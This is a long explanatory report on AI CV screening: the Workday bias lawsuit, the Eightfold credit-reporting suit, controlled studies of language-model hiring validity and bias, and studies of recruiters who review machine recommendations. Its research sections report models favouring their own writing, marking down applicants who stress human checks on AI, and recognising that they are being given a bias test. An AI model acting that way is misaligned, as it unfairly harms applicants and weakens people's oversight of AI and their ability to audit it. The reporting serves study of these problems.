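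The same ruling let Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim. She alleges that screening software can infer illness from "proxy indicators" such as medical leave or gaps in employment. If a tool is trained on the records of people an employer has already hired, and few of them ever took a year off work, it might give a lower score to someone who spent a year in cancer treatment, even without information about the illness. Workday says its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics such as disability, but that would not prevent this kind of error. To find it, someone would have to compare the scores of equally able applicants with and without such gaps.

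Lin did not rule that Workday's tools use these proxies. Workday argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the theory and did not dispute that her allegations were detailed enough, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Lin dismissed a separate race claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiff lacked permission to add it. ITPro reported that the ruling cleared the way for a class action, but Lin has not yet decided whether to certify one.

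The plaintiffs asked her to do so in September, for claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, the 15,000 people could still sue individually, but the plaintiffs say the cost and complexity would make this unrealistic, as Hoff reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026).

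### Is a low rank a rejection?

Workday describes itself in its November filing as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs argue that its software takes part in those decisions by determining who gets serious consideration. In her 2025 order, Lin wrote that taking part in a decision includes more than rejecting someone automatically, and that a "low" score could count as the denial of a recommendation. She left it to the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or "good" score would count too.

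Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and recruiters read the top 100 applications. At two minutes per application, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reading all 5,000 would take more than four weeks of full-time work. The recruiters choose ten people to interview, and the system later sends everyone else a rejection.

Workday's description is accurate for the top 100 applicants, because a person read each application and could disagree with the software. Nobody read the application of the woman ranked 2,500th, though a recruiter would have read it if the software had ranked it 50th. The ranking therefore ruled out an interview for her and the other 4,899 people below the cut-off, so the employer had in effect delegated those rejections to the software.

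Workday could reply that without the software, the recruiters would still not have read all 5,000 applications. They might have read the first 100 to arrive, and the woman would have lost her chance by applying on the second day. A good ranking should find better candidates than the order of arrival does, but the ranking still decides which applications are read. Any method of choosing which 100 to read is a selection method, and employers can be liable for the effects of a simple method as well as a complicated one.

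The plaintiffs' argument is much weaker for employers that had the AI features off, or whose recruiters read every application before looking at its score, because a low rank would not have kept anyone's application from being read. Employers' records could help to identify these employers by showing how many applications someone opened before rejecting them. If recruiters opened 4,900 of the 5,000, Workday's account would be plausible for that job, although they may not have read each application carefully.

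### How the plaintiffs could prove disparate impact

The plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. As Lin sets out for the age claim, they have to show a significant disadvantage to a protected group, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disadvantage. Even then, the defendant can win by justifying the practice. For race and sex claims, it generally has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, while for age claims a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

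The plaintiffs' experts say they found large disparities. According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs say in the class motion that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected result and rejections of women more than 15. A standard deviation measures how much a result would normally vary by chance. Chance alone would produce a gap of two or more standard deviations about one time in 20, and a gap of 18 practically never.

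The number of standard deviations grows with the number of applicants, so it does not measure the size of the disadvantage. Suppose 30% of one group and 29% of another advance, with 1.4 million people in each. The gap is about 18 standard deviations, but the impact ratio is 0.97. In the earlier example with a ratio of 0.70, the gap is less than 5 standard deviations because each group had only 1,000 people. Lin will need the selection rates as well to judge how much harm Workday's tools might have done.

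She will also need comparisons between people who applied for the same job. In this invented example, each employer treats older and younger applicants identically:

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, where 50% advance | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 |
| Advertising agency, where 10% advance | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 |
| Both together | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

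The combined figures give an impact ratio of 0.43, but only because more of the older applicants chose the employer that rejects almost everyone.

Even a gap within one job might come from the recruiters rather than the software. To separate the two, the plaintiffs need to know whether each AI feature was on, how it scored each applicant, whether a recruiter then opened the application, and what happened to it. They could also compare selection rates at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) criticises Lin for referring mostly to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The definition matters for causation because Workday says two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, in which case a disparity in Spotlight's scores would prove nothing about Candidate Skills Match.

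Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that, in the plaintiffs' own statements, the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features responded the same way as nearly 500 that had not, with rejection or silence. These numbers weaken many individuals' claims, because fewer than one in five of those employers had enabled a feature that could have affected them. But the similar responses are poor evidence that the features make no difference. If employers with AI screening advanced 3% of applicants and the others advanced 5%, most people would get little but rejection or silence from both, even though their chances were 40% lower with the AI.

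### The missing data

The age claim, the only one with a certified collective so far, may be the hardest to prove. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation year could often stand in for age. Graduation year would misclassify someone who finished a degree at 45, and some applicants leave it out because they fear age discrimination.

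The plaintiffs have also had difficulty getting the rest of the data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. The data is on Workday's servers, but she found that the company had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to work out a solution.

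She also let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but outsiders cannot give that assurance much weight without seeing the results. Maatman and colleagues recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of their bias testing too. If many companies take this advice, applicants will have to depend more on audits that the law requires employers to publish.

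Beeler did order Workday to produce official records on the make-up of its own workforce. She considered them relevant because Workday hires with the same AI tools, so the records might show what it knew about disparities.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would have an easier time than private plaintiffs because it can demand records before anyone files a lawsuit. It supported Mobley in 2024. But on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC's guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for disparate impact has also disappeared. In November 2026 Mills still described this as the federal position in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000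 Workday Claims* (2026).

The order did not repeal any statute. As Labor and Employment Law Insights points out, courts have accepted disparate-impact claims for decades, and private plaintiffs can still bring them. They now have to pay for the investigation themselves, and they cannot begin until they suspect that software screened them.

### Dividing responsibility between vendor and employer

The simplest arrangement would make only the employer liable. The employer decides whether to use the tool and how many applications to read, and it can reverse a rejection. Liability would also give it a reason to examine the tool carefully before buying it. Connecticut has adopted part of this reasoning. Since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool.

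But an employer with 40 vacancies a year may have too few applicants to detect a disparity, and it can't examine how the vendor trained the model. The vendor serves thousands of employers, so it could find a fault by testing the tool across many of them, then fix it for everyone. That is the practical case for making vendors liable. According to Seyfarth's summary of her reasoning, Lin was also concerned about a gap in the law. If a vendor deliberately built a tool to exclude a group, employers who used it unknowingly would not have intended to discriminate. Nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as the employers' agent.

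Workday objects that it can't control what its customers do. See and Tyman, in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), similarly doubt that most employers would say they "delegate" rejections to the software. In a brief supporting Mobley, the EEOC had proposed a test that partly addresses this. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains that the test would treat a vendor as an agent if the employer gave it significant authority, which could include relying on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs. A vendor would then be liable when recruiters depend on its ranking, but probably not when they ignore it.

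The vendor and the employer can both contribute to the same disparity, the vendor by producing scores that differ between age groups and the employer by choosing a cut-off that magnifies the effect of that difference. Suppose half of the 5,000 applicants are 40 or over and their scores average 2.5 points lower than those of the younger half. Within each half, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If recruiters read only the top 100 applications, about 65 will be from younger applicants and 35 from older ones, an impact ratio of 0.54. If they read the top 2,500, about 1,375 will be from younger applicants and 1,125 from older ones, and the ratio rises to 0.82.

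It would therefore make sense to hold the vendor responsible for differences in scores that the requirements of the job don't explain, and the employer responsible for its cut-off score and for checking the results. The vendor should also have to give employers the records they need for that check, so that neither can refer an applicant to the other for the data. California law already allows for some of this division. An employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable too, under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court. Lin applied that decision in June.

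Vendors and employers can also agree in their contract that one will reimburse the other for damages. An applicant can still sue either of them, but an employer that expects the vendor to cover its losses has less reason to look for errors.

### The Eightfold lawsuit and the right to see a report

In January 2026, job applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, another company that ranks candidates, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This federal law regulates companies that compile reports on people for others to use in decisions about credit, housing or employment. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered personal information about them from unverified outside sources and ranked them by their "likelihood of success", without their knowledge or consent. The court would have to decide whether such a ranking counts as a report under the Act.

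If it does, applicants gain rights that discrimination law does not give them. The company that compiles a report must take reasonable steps to make it accurate and must investigate information that applicants dispute. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Suppose the software misreads a date and records 2 years of experience for a woman who has 12. She would have no discrimination claim unless such errors fell more heavily on a protected group. With a copy of the report, she could spot the mistake and ask for a correction without needing statistics on thousands of other people.

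This form of appeal would tell people when they have something to appeal against. It works best for factual errors, and only if the employer waits for the correction before filling the job. It would do little for someone in Hughes's position if the software lowered her score because her record correctly showed a year away from work. She would still need to compare her treatment with that of many other applicants, using data that only the vendor and the employers have.

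## How well language models rank job applications: controlled tests

The plaintiffs in the Workday case can't get most of the records that would show how Workday's tools score people. Researchers avoid this problem by writing job applications themselves and giving them to large language models. Most researchers test general models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so employers can use the results to learn what to expect if they ask one of these models to screen applicants, but the results are not evidence about Workday's software.

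The tests address two questions that people often confuse. Validity is whether the model picks the better-qualified applicant, and fairness is whether it treats equally qualified applicants alike. Neither guarantees the other. A lottery would be fair but would ignore qualifications, and a screener that always picked the stronger applicant would still be unfair if it broke every tie in favour of men.

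### How a paired test works

Researchers can study both questions by writing two applications that differ in one feature and seeing whether the model's decision changes. The decision should favour an applicant who has an extra skill that the job requires, but it should stay the same if only the names differ.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles written for about 6,000 real American job postings. The two people in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to offering the person a phone interview.

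GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%,

so White names advanced 2.12 percentage points more often. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would divide about evenly, with 698 on each side, give or take 40. Chance would practically never produce 953.

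The gap looks smaller as an impact ratio. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced 91% of all applicants, so the two rates were roughly 92% and 90%, a ratio of about 0.98. But a model that advances so many applicants does little screening, and a stricter cut-off could magnify the same bias.

### Does the model pick the better applicant?

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on applications for 186 advertised jobs. For each job, they had AI models write an application that met the requirements exactly. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications. The tested models compared two applications at a time and could decline to choose. Because the researchers had controlled the qualifications, they knew the correct answer to each comparison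 in advance.

When the applicants differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 99% of pairs and GPT-5 in 98–99%, depending on which AI model had written the applications. When they differed by only one, the rates fell to 87–93% for Claude Sonnet 4, 83–90% for GPT-5, and 50–59% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Small differences are probably common among applicants for competitive jobs, so the lower rates better indicate how the models would perform in real hiring.

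GPT-5 failed to pick the stronger applicant in about 13.5% of the closest pairs. About nine in ten of its errors across all pairs were refusals to choose, and in the rest it chose the weaker applicant. If that split also holds for the closest pairs, it chose the weaker applicant in 1% to 2% of them. An employer could send the pairs it declined to a recruiter as a form of exception review. If the employer instead made the model choose, and its choices in those pairs were no better than chance, it would pick the weaker applicant in about 7% of the closest pairs.

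The models' share of correct choices was on average nine percentage points lower for real CVs than for synthetic ones. Castleman and colleagues took the real CVs from an online forum and anonymised them. Real CVs are less tidy and may mention a qualification in only half a sentence.

Some newer models have a different weakness and favour the CV that comes second. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used the same approach to test four models that anyone can download, with 210 CVs and 14 jobs. All four picked the stronger of two applicants more often when her CV came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked her less than half the time when her CV came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a slight advantage for whoever came first in a list of four. Which position helps seems to depend on the model or the task, so an employer should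 run each comparison in both orders or have the model score every application separately.

When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the weakened CV every time it was asked for a yes or no. They also found that the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two of the other models. An employer that rejects everyone scoring under 60 may therefore start rejecting quite different people after changing models, even if it keeps the same cutoff.

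### Race and sex: an early bias that reversed

Studies from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about race and sex. As Vohra and Ravikiran recount, some found that models penalised minority applicants, while others with a similar design found that models favoured women and minorities. Part of the explanation is probably that models changed. These are some of Gao and colleagues' results, with a positive gap meaning that White names did better:

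| Model and release | Only the White name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

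GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of the 14 models to favour White names. Nine later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favoured women. The largest gap between the sexes was 5.80 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that advanced about 25% of applicants. That gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just under the usual warning level.

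Gao and colleagues think that the training meant to make models fairer overcorrected at first and has since improved. Castleman and colleagues also suspect overcorrection. When they made models choose between equally qualified applicants, most models chose White men least often, but GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups.

The most recent models do better still. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and sex showed a statistically reliable difference. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The 2024 reports of a penalty against Black applicants therefore no longer describe the leading models, at least when a name is the only clue to race. However,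 GLM-5.1 still showed a preference for Black names in 2026, which is also unequal treatment.

A model can treat two groups almost equally on average and still make many inconsistent decisions about individual applicants. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no average gap between Black and White names, yet in 11.7% of pairs it advanced one applicant and rejected the other although only their names differed. Those decisions nearly cancelled out across the two groups. Roy and colleagues found no average effect of Indian surnames associated with caste, but the same model scored one IT application 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Elsewhere, the lower-caste surname scored higher.

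Names may not cause all these differences. Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, even on the setting meant to prevent this. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that some ranking models reacted about as strongly to edits unrelated to race or sex as to edits that signalled them. To separate random variation from the effect of names, an employer can submit some applications twice, unchanged. If 8% of those decisions differ, a name test in which 8% differ is mostly measuring random variation.

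Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications with identical content and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of bias or fairness. This fell to 2% when they disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications. With identical content, the models ranked all four applicants equal every time, whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby, so that result reveals little about how the models would rank real applicants.

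### Age and disability

Researchers have done much less testing for age bias, the basis of the collective action against Workday. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when responding to general statements about whether organisations gain more from hiring older or younger people. A model that favours older workers in such responses may still score their applications lower.

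Age is also difficult to isolate in a pair of applications. If two applicants have the same ten years of experience but one graduated in 1995 and the other in 2015, the older one has unexplained years on her CV. If she lists more experience to fill them, the two CVs differ in experience as well as age. Researchers could test several versions of the pair and check whether the result holds in all of them.

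*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) compared applicants of the same race, sex, qualifications and experience. Models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to say. Employers often ask this question to monitor diversity, and they can easily withhold the answer from the model. Withholding it would not help someone like Jill Hughes, who claims that software can infer illness from a gap in employment.

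### Why removing names is not enough

An employer may delete names from CVs to prevent bias before a model reads them, but other details can still suggest an applicant's sex and ethnicity. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied such details in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote 100 neutral CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one sex and one of four ethnic groups. One variant might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, another Tamil and classical Indian dance. None of the added details was a job requirement.

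The tested models could identify the ethnicity and sex each CV was meant to suggest, scoring at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex, where 1 means no mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score stayed high as long as the CV listed languages, but fell to 0.13 without them. Across 18 models, the hiring results favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking a model to explain its decision sometimes widened the gaps.

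These results are the opposite of those from many of the name tests, where women and Black applicants did better. Singapore's ethnic groups differ from America's, and the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so most real CVs would give weaker clues. Even so, a model that passes an American name test may treat people differently because of the languages they speak. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about disability, which a model can often infer from other details.

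AI writing tools can add clues to an applicant's gender that remain after the name is deleted. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had five models write German CVs from 30 real profiles, combining each profile with 40 names. They then deleted the names and made the job titles gender-neutral. A simple statistical program could still reliably distinguish CVs written for men's names from those written for women's, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. The differences between CVs written for Turkish and German names were much weaker. The study does not show that a screening model would use these clues.

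An employer should also remove details the job doesn't require, such as hobbies, but keep languages for jobs that need them. It should then compare results by group, as with any other screening method.

### When AI reads what AI wrote

Many applicants now use the same AI models as the employers who screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested nine models on 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. Each model wrote a new summary paragraph from the rest of the CV, then chose between its own version and the original, which described the same person.

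Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for features of the writing such as length and vocabulary, the five larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. At the top of that range, GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The AI summaries might have been better in ways the adjustment missed, though in a smaller test three of the models still chose their own summaries when human raters preferred the originals.

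Xu and colleagues had models shortlist four of ten CVs. Five had summaries written by people, and the other five were for the same applicants but had summaries written by the model. The CVs with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Telling the models to ignore who wrote a summary reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Adding the votes of two very small models reduced GPT-4o's 82-point gap to 30. This may overstate the improvement, because two models voting at random would together outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time, which alone would halve the gap to 41 points. Before using such a panel, an employer should check that it still picks the stronger applicant.

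Xu and colleagues found much weaker and less consistent preferences when a model compared its own writing with another model's. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues studied that situation in more detail in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026). For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. The study included 414,000 evaluations.

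When the evaluators saw only the cover letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. They mostly rewarded letters that were easy to read and closely matched the job advertisement. Some also favoured their own letters, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did not when it also saw the CV.

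Small differences in score can still change who gets an interview. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their place in the top half because of this difference in writing model, in addition to about two who would have lost their place even if everyone had used the same model. This combination is probably rare, since someone without a paid subscription is more likely to use a free chatbot than to run a model on a laptop. The large effects in Xu and colleagues' study also come from older models that compared summaries alone, so an employer that shows the model the whole application should expect smaller effects.

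What applicants write about AI can also affect how models rank them. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 CVs and had seven models compare the versions. Expressing trust in AI, rather than mentioning it neutrally, helped applicants with some models and hurt them with others. But all seven models marked down applicants who stressed checking AI's work and keeping decisions with people. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one by 81 percentage points. The effect was limited when candidates' qualifications also differed. Still, an employer hiring someone to approve an agent's payments may want the kind of applicant these models mark down.

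### One model, many employers

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and 10,000 qualified people apply to all five. If the employers' errors are unrelated, all five will reject about three people (10,000 × 0.2⁵). If they use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, they will all reject the same 2,000 people. No employer could see the difference in its own records, because its error rate is 20% either way.

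Real employers fall between these extremes. They advertise different jobs, set different cut-offs and write different instructions, and the inconsistency that Roy and colleagues found would give some applicants a better result on the next attempt. But using different models may not make employers' errors independent. The nine evaluators that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked candidates very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, and all of them marked down letters from the same small models. Such agreement is good when the rankings are right, but Castleman and colleagues found some errors that more than half of their models made.

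None of these studies followed real applicants from one employer to the next, and Derek Mobley's rejections alone can't show such a pattern. A vendor that serves many employers could look for people who met the requirements of dozens of jobs but scored low for all of them. Employers could also reserve a few interviews for applicants chosen at random from below the cut-off, so that a low score would not always exclude the same people.

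### The comparison with human screeners

It is fair to compare AI screening with the human screening it replaces, which has favoured White names in experiments. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black names (an impact ratio of 0.67). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and, according to Gao and colleagues, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

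Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the average large employer's. The comparison is rough, because the model advanced 91% of applicants and employers call back far fewer. For the newest models, though, the name tests support the defenders, because a model with no measurable gap between Black and White names does better on that measure than the average large employer did.

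A model is also much easier to test than a recruiter. An employer can run 24,000 pairs of applications through it before screening anyone, then change the instructions and run them again. Recruiters would get tired and notice the pattern. Being easier to test only helps if the employer does the testing, uses its own job advertisements and cut-off, and repeats the test whenever the model changes. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026, so a test of one version is a poor guide to the next.

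The case is weaker for validity. These studies did not test experienced recruiters on the same pairs of applicants, so we can't tell whether GPT-5's 83% to 90% on close pairs is better or worse than a recruiter's result. Recruiters at different companies also make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one has another chance elsewhere.

### From synthetic applicants to real hires

In the validity tests, the stronger applicant had all of the weaker one's qualifications and at least one more. Most real choices are less clear. One applicant may have a degree and two years of experience, while another has eight years of experience and no degree. Neither choice is correct until the employer decides what the job needs, and a model that passes the tests could still weigh those qualifications badly.

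The tests also end before anyone starts work, so they don't measure job performance. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a study from the hiring-software company Eightfold, comes closer to real hiring. According to Castleman and colleagues, it measured accuracy by the overlap between a model's choices and the people employers had already hired. But a model can score well on that measure by repeating the employers' past mistakes.

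To find out whether a ranking predicts good work, an employer would have to interview some of the applicants it ranked low. It could mix 50 of them, chosen at random, with 50 from the top and hide the scores from the interviewers. If the interviewers recommended 20 from the top group and 18 from the bottom one, the ranking would be of little use in choosing whom to interview. If they recommended 20 and 2, the ranking would be useful, but an employer relying on it would still have rejected 2 applicants whom the interviewers recommended.

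## Recruiters who review machine recommendations: Jobindex and a controlled experiment

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. An imperfect model may do little harm if reviewers catch most of its mistakes. Whether they do seems to depend heavily on what information they have besides the recommendation.

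Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates on behalf of employers, and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. In 2023 Jobindex added a model that scores how well each CV matches the job advertisement. It shows the recruiter 100 recommended candidates before she starts her own search, and she can go through them or ignore them.

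Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped them for the other 21,695. Jobindex never let the model contact anyone by itself, so Kaya and Bogers worked out what would have happened if it had. If a recruiter contacted 20 people about a job, Kaya and Bogers took the model's top 20.

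Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness among people whose CVs were online that month by dividing the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted. This is the impact ratio again, except that it can exceed 1 when a larger share of women is contacted. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters. It stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred missing genders from first names. When they tested this method on people whose gender they knew, it assigned a gender to 94.5% of them and was almost always right.

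| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone (hypothetical) | All | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | Skipped | 0.813 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommendations | Checked | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters' own searches afterwards | Checked | 0.876 |
| Recommendations and later searches together | Checked | 0.854 |

If the database held equal numbers of women and men, the model alone would have contacted 70 women for every 100 men. Recruiters who checked its list and then ran their own searches would have contacted 85 women for every 100 men. The model may have learned to favor men from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos.

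The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.650 among the recommended candidates whose entries they saw to 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention led to fairer choices. They also suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more varied shortlist, which would require them to guess gender from other details. The more balanced lists did not seem to put candidates off, since jobs with a higher ratio received very slightly more positive replies.

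### What the Jobindex comparison cannot rule out

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce fairer lists than either does alone. But recruiters chose whether to check the recommendations for each job, based partly on the job's difficulty and industry, so the two sets of jobs differ. If recruiters tended to skip the recommendations for jobs that attract mostly men, the ratio for those jobs would be lower for that reason alone.

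The model's own picks suggest that something like this happened. Their ratio was 0.710 for the checked jobs and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the skipped ones. The same model made both sets of picks, so the difference of about 0.03 presumably comes from the jobs. Recruiters who checked the list had an advantage of only 0.041 over those who skipped it (0.854 − 0.813), and the difference in jobs could explain most of it. (The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, but that compares 0.813 with 0.876, a figure that excludes the candidates recruiters took from the list.) To find out whether it does, Jobindex would have to decide at random which jobs come with recommendations.

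The comparison within the checked jobs is more convincing because both groups were chosen for the same vacancies. The ratio rose from 0.710 for the model's top picks to 0.791 for the people recruiters chose from its list, so the recruiters did correct part of the imbalance.

A more balanced list is not necessarily more accurate. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. An agency with many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses would have a ratio below 1 even if it chose perfectly. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so nobody can check whether the women recruiters added were better candidates than the men they replaced. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, was the only author with access to the data.

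### Four good applicants for three places

In the experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), reviewers could not search for candidates themselves. The researchers recruited 528 participants online in the United States and showed them a job description, five CVs and an AI's recommendations. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, and the fifth lacked the qualifications for the job. Of the four, two were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, depending on the version. Names and student associations indicated each man's race.

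With four good applicants for three places, a participant who avoided the unqualified one had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the White applicants got two places. They wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias. The moderate bias matched what they had measured in three real language models, and the severe bias recommended men of only one race. Some participants saw a bias that fitted common American stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse. These are the results for eight well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

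| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White men | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, participants treated the groups equally. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted severe bias only slightly. The results for eight low-paid jobs were similar. Participants favoured White men 85% of the time when the recommendations were severely biased towards them, and 14% of the time when they were severely biased against them.

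Distrusting the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. When it recommended only non-White men for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White men than without any recommendations. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when a severe bias followed the stereotypes, but by 49 points when it reversed them. They may have been alert only to the kind of bias they expected.

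Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to reduce the effect. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose Black and Hispanic men for well-paid jobs about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. Employers already use such tests in training, so this would be easy to adopt. However, none of the comparisons between individual pairs of conditions was statistically significant, so the result justifies another experiment but doesn't prove that the test works as a remedy.

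The design also made agreement unusually easy, because the four men were equally good and a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can settle close decisions, but not that a recruiter would accept a clearly weaker applicant because software recommended him. The AI never recommended the unqualified man. Participants still picked him in 345 of 2,300 trials, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, so the results come from trials in which participants were more attentive. Most participants were also not professional recruiters. Close decisions are common in real hiring, though, and small biases in them can add up to a large disadvantage for one group.

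### Why reviewers agree with the machine

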